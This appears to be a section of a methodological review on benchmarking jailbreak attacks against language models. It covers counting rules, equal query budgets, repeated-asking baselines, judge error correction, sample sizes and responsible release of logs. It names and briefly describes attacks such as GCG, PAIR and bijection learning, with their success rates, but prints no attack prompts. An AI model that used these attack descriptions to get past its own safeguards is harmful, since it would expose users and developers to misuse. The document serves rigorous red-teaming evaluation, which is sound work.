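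Another survey, *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, notes that papers may test the same named attack with different helper models, sampling settings, budgets and judges. It therefore checks whether a comparison gives every attack the same helper model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for the effort an iterative attack takes as well as its success.

The industry consortium MLCommons has a jailbreak benchmark with detailed grading rules for each type of hazard. Beyer and colleagues mention the consortium's AILuminate benchmark as a step toward larger test sets. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to use "standardised protocols and tools" and to document adversarial testing. The US standards agency NIST recommends red-teaming in its 2024 profile for generative AI. Neither document defines a counting rule,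 a budget or a baseline for comparing attacks, so researchers must choose their own.

### The claim and the counting rule

A comparison should start with a written claim. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend stating the criterion of success, the population of goals and the attacker's conditions, which they call a probabilistic threat model. The claim should be specific enough that results could show it to be false, such as "Attack A succeeds on more requests for dangerous instructions than attack B, with 50 responses per goal from this model at temperature 0.8." "Attack A is stronger than attack B" is too vague to test.

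The claim should also state the purpose of the research. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, distinguish research that exposes real vulnerabilities from research that advances scientific understanding, and they want researchers to state which kind they are doing. A paper that exposes a vulnerability may need only one confirmed success. Writing the claim down takes little time, but authors usually have to accept a narrower headline as a result.

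The protocol has to specify the test conditions in detail. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several setups a careful researcher might choose. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on details such as the model's numerical precision and the template that formats its messages. Without a system message, it was 47%. A 10-point gap between two attacks run under different setups may therefore come from the formatting.

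Researchers should choose the counting rule before they see any results. Otherwise they can try one-shot, best-of-10 and best-of-50 and report whichever makes their attack look best. Fixing the rule loses no information if they save every response, because anyone can apply the other rules later.

### Budgets, baselines and tuned rivals

Every attack should get the same maximum number of responses from the target model, and the paper should plot success against the number used. It should report calls to helper models, computation and one-time human work in separate columns. With 200 goals and up to 50 tries per goal, each attack needs at most 10,000 responses.

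Attacks that stop at the first success need fewer tries. But if a person later decides that the judge wrongly counted that response as a success, nobody knows whether a later try would have succeeded. Researchers can avoid this by continuing to the full budget on a random sample of goals.

Repeating the request without the attack should get the same 50 tries, to show what the attack adds. This requires another 10,000 responses but no helper model or search, so it takes little compute compared with an attack such as GCG.

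Tuning the competing attacks will probably take more model responses than the final test. Trying 20 settings of one attack on 50 development goals, with 50 tries per goal, takes up to 50,000 responses. A group that can't generate that many can try fewer settings, as long as it tries the same number for its own attack.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that researchers publish the results for all the settings they tried. They would report the best and mean ASR, together with two further measures. The variant sensitivity measure is

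$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}},$$

which is 0 if every setting works equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage is the share of goals on which at least one setting succeeded.

One evaluation of PAIR on Mistral 7B used three instruction templates for the helper model and one, two or three rounds of rewriting, for nine settings in total. The best setting had an ASR of 69% and the mean was 39.7%, so the VSM was 0.425. The three templates together covered 88% of the goals. A developer who looked only at the 69% would underestimate how many requests an attacker could get answered by switching templates.

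Both measures are harder to interpret when settings have different budgets. The best setting used three rounds, while six of the other eight used only one or two. Among the three settings with three rounds, the mean was 59% and the VSM only 0.14, so most of the sensitivity came from the number of rounds. Union coverage has a similar problem, because running all three templates takes up to nine responses per goal instead of three. If the templates had succeeded independently of one another at the same rates, they would have covered about 93% of goals. Testing whether they complement each other would require comparing the 88% union coverage with the coverage from running the best template three times.

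The mean also depends on which settings the researchers include. If they add nine settings that never work, the mean halves and the VSM rises to 0.71, although the attack is the same. Maple and colleagues therefore ask authors to list the settings they tested. They argue that this takes little extra work, since authors often run several settings before choosing one. It seems a good addition to a comparison at equal budgets, but not a replacement for one.

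### Human labels for each attack

A judge's errors can vary across targets and attacks, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its performance separately for each target and each attack, as appropriate. The labelers should not know which attack produced a response, though they will sometimes be able to tell from the style.

Under a best-of-50 rule, the relevant false positive rate is the share of goals on which the judge reports a success when none of the 50 responses actually succeeds. Measuring this directly for 50 goals takes 2,500 human labels per attack, or about $4,600 at the $1.84 per response that Souly and colleagues paid. Having people check only the response that the judge marked as a success for each goal costs at most about $370 for 200 goals. That check removes false successes but can't find real ones that the judge missed, so people should also read a sample of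 rejected responses.

Comparing only the overall rates can hide a judge's errors. One measure in Security Cube is the difference between the ASR according to the judge and according to people. If a judge wrongly passes ten responses and wrongly rejects ten others, the difference is zero. Feiyue Xu and colleagues also report a measure of accuracy on individual responses, which would reveal such errors.

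### New goals, missing parts and repeated runs

The final test needs goals and at least one target that nobody used while developing or tuning the attack. Feiyue Xu and colleagues wrote new goals with little overlap with HarmBench and reran their 13 attacks on them. On DeepSeek-V3, GPTFuzzer was second best on HarmBench, with 88.5%, but second to last on the new goals, with 12%. This doesn't prove that GPTFuzzer was overfitted, since the new goals may suit it less well, but a ranking that changes this much is a poor guide to how attacks perform on requests in general.

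A target could also do well because its developer trained it on the public goals. To test this, Feiyue Xu and colleagues trained two older models on HarmBench. The mean ASR fell by about 28 points on HarmBench and by 26 on the new goals. Most of the improvement carried over to requests the models had not seen, which makes memorized goals less of a concern.

Held-out goals add little expense beyond the work of writing them and removing near-duplicates. Testing a second target model roughly doubles the cost, so a group with a small budget may prefer to make a claim about one model.

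Researchers who claim that a particular idea makes an attack work also have to run the attack without that idea. Maple and colleagues' other experiment shows why, although they designed it for a different purpose. They tested bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a letter code through examples and then sends the request in that code. They ran it in 36 settings, varying the number of examples and the number of letters the code leaves unchanged.

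On all three models, the best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request wasn't encoded. On Mistral 7B, the six settings without encoding averaged an ASR of 66%, and the 30 with a real code averaged 6%. Someone who saw only the best result, 81%, might credit it to the code, even though that setting didn't use one. These models are fairly small, and a code may help more against models that can learn it better. Testing each new part this way takes one more run, so an attack with four new parts needs at least four.

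Finally, researchers should repeat the whole search with different random seeds. A lucky start can affect many goals at once, particularly in an attack such as AutoDAN-Turbo, which applies what it learned on earlier goals to later ones. Sampling more responses to the final prompts would not reveal this. Three runs take three times the computation and still give only a rough idea of how much the results vary, so researchers may have to repeat attacks that need a lot of computation on only a subset of goals.

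Reporting the success rate of each run is better than reporting a single stability score. Feiyue Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of 12 questions and measured stability by the standard deviation of the results, with lower values meaning more stable. But ten failures have a standard deviation of zero, just as ten successes do. By this measure Best-of-N (0.16) is much more stable than ReNeLLM (0.44), although its mean ASR over the ten models was 18%, compared with 67% for ReNeLLM.

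### How many goals are enough?

In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the rewriting attack succeeded on 64% of 50 goals on Vicuna. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 50% to 76%. With 200 goals it would run from 57% to 70%, because halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many goals.

Comparing two attacks takes even more goals. Suppose their true success rates are 60% and 50%, and each attack runs on its own random sample of goals. Researchers then need almost 400 goals per attack to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful goals, and HarmBench has 400 that don't involve images.

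Running both attacks on the same goals usually makes the comparison more precise, since a goal that is hard for one is often hard for the other. The analysis then depends on the goals where exactly one attack succeeded. Near-duplicate goals should count as one group. Reporting an interval takes a few lines of code, but Beyer and colleagues found that papers in this field rarely do it. An interval does not correct for a biased judge or unrepresentative goals.

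### A worked case

Suppose a team tests two attacks on 200 goals. Attack A gets 50 tries per goal and has an ASR of 60%, while attack B gets five tries and has an ASR of 45%. The team also runs repeated asking at both budgets. The judge's TPR is 0.9 at both budgets, but its FPR rises from 0.05 with five tries to 0.20 with 50, because more tries give it more chances to mistake a failure for a success. The example assumes that these mistakes cluster on certain goals; if they were independent, the FPR with 50 tries would be about 0.40. The last column applies the usual correction for judge errors.

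| Method | Tries per goal | Measured ASR | FPR | Corrected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 50 | 60% | 0.20 | 57% |
| Repeated asking | 50 | 55% | 0.20 | 50% |
| Attack B | 5 | 45% | 0.05 | 47% |
| Repeated asking | 5 | 12% | 0.05 | 8% |

A's corrected gain over repeated asking is about 7 points, and B's is about 39. If $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the measured rates for the attack and for repeated asking, each on $n$ goals, the standard error of the gain is

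$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}\sqrt{\frac{m_1(1-m_1)+m_0(1-m_0)}{n}}.$$

This gives about 7 points for A and 5 for B. The 95% interval is therefore about −7 to 21 points for A's gain and about 29 to 49 for B's. B clearly does better than five plain requests, but A may do no better than 50 plain requests.

None of this shows that B is the better attack, because the team never ran the two with the same budget. With five tries, A might succeed on hardly any goals or on as many as 57%. With 50 tries, B would succeed on at least 47%, assuming that its first five tries stay the same, but it might do no better. The two gains also have different ceilings, since repeated asking already succeeds on half the goals with 50 tries and no attack could gain more than 50 points there.

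An attacker with 50 tries could also use B for the first five and then ask plainly 45 times. If B's successes are unrelated to those of repeated asking, the combination would reach roughly 73%, well above A's rate. If B succeeds only on goals that repeated asking would also achieve, the combination would reach only about 50%. The team can't tell which is the case from the four success rates, so it needs the list of goals on which each method succeeded.

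That list would also improve the standard errors, which treat the samples as independent although all the methods used the same goals. Suppose A succeeded on 12 goals where asking failed, and asking succeeded on two where A failed. The standard error of A's gain would fall below 3 points, and the gain would be fairly convincing. If the counts were instead 40 and 30, the measured rates would be the same but the standard error would be 6 points, leaving the gain doubtful.

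The calculation also assumes that the judge's error rates are known and are the same for each attack and its baseline. If the FPR were 0.30 on A's responses and 0.20 on its baseline's, A's corrected rate would fall to 50% and its gain would disappear. A similar error matters much less for B, which would still gain about 32 points if the FPR on its responses rose from 0.05 to 0.15.

The obvious next experiment is to run both attacks and the baseline on the same goals with up to 50 tries and plot all three curves.

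### Logs that don't help attackers

Other researchers can check a comparison only if they have its records. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often cannot correct a bad counting rule or a poor judge afterward unless the original team kept very detailed logs. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs were not detailed enough.

Publishing everything is risky because people can immediately use a working prompt to misuse a current model. Chao and colleagues publish their prompts anyway, partly because developers can train models to resist them, and they expect the benefits to outweigh the harm. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that making known attacks easier to run with a toolkit can also make them easier to misuse, and call for responsible release.

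Many checks don't need the text of the prompts and responses, so a compromise is possible. A public table could list the verdict, the number of tokens and the number of helper calls for each try at each goal. Anyone could then redraw the curves, apply another counting rule or count the goals on which only one attack succeeded. Checking the judge requires the responses. The authors could share those, and the prompts, with vetted researchers after the model's developer has had time to respond. The extra work is mostly administrative, since someone has to store the files and answer requests for years. For old models and published attacks, withholding the text protects very little.

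### Objections to the protocol

Some of the most important targets are commercial models that their developers can change without notice. Rando and colleagues argue that this makes it nearly impossible to reproduce results or compare methods on them. If a second team gets a lower success rate, it can't tell whether the first team made a mistake or the developer fixed the weakness.

Researchers can compare attacks fairly on a particular date even if the provider may update the model, though no protocol can make the result repeatable. They can take the goals in random order and run every method on one goal before moving to the next, so that an update affects all methods about equally. Sending the same plain requests at the start and the end may reveal a large change in the model. These steps don't help if the provider detects and blocks one attack halfway through, although a sudden drop in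 success for that attack alone would be a warning sign. The targets should also include an open model with fixed weights, so that others can repeat at least part of the study exactly.

Rando and colleagues also argue, more fundamentally, that the problem itself is poorly defined. Harm has no formal definition, attackers may send any text at all, and people still find stronger attacks than automated searches do. A careful ranking of automated attacks therefore doesn't show how a model would hold up against a skilled person. For scientific questions, Rando and colleagues recommend narrower problems that researchers can define exactly. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly proposes splitting the field's problem into smaller ones. The mathematics questions that Nikolić and colleagues trained models to refuse are a good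 example, because anyone can check the answers. But an attack that gets algebra answered may fail on dangerous requests, so such tests can only supplement the other tests.

Real attackers don't work within equal budgets. They use whatever works, combine methods and stop when they have what they want. This is a good reason to measure how much an attacker with, say, $1,000 could achieve with any mixture of methods. But a claim that a new attack is a better method still needs a comparison at equal budgets, because otherwise the new attack might succeed more often only because it had more tries. A curve of success against budget helps with both questions, since readers can compare attacks at the same budget and look up the budget that a particular attacker is likely to have.

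The most practical objection is cost. Comparing two attacks and a baseline on 200 goals, with 50 tries per goal and three full runs, can take 90,000 responses from the target model before any tuning. Many academic groups can't pay for that on a commercial model. But Beyer and colleagues point out that small and inconsistent samples only move the cost to later researchers, who have to rerun every baseline on their own selection of goals.

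A small group can save money by making a narrower claim. With 200 goals and five tries per goal, comparing one attack with one rival and with repeated asking takes at most 3,000 responses in a single run. The paper could then make a claim about five tries on one model, and a group with more money could extend the curves later if the logs are available.
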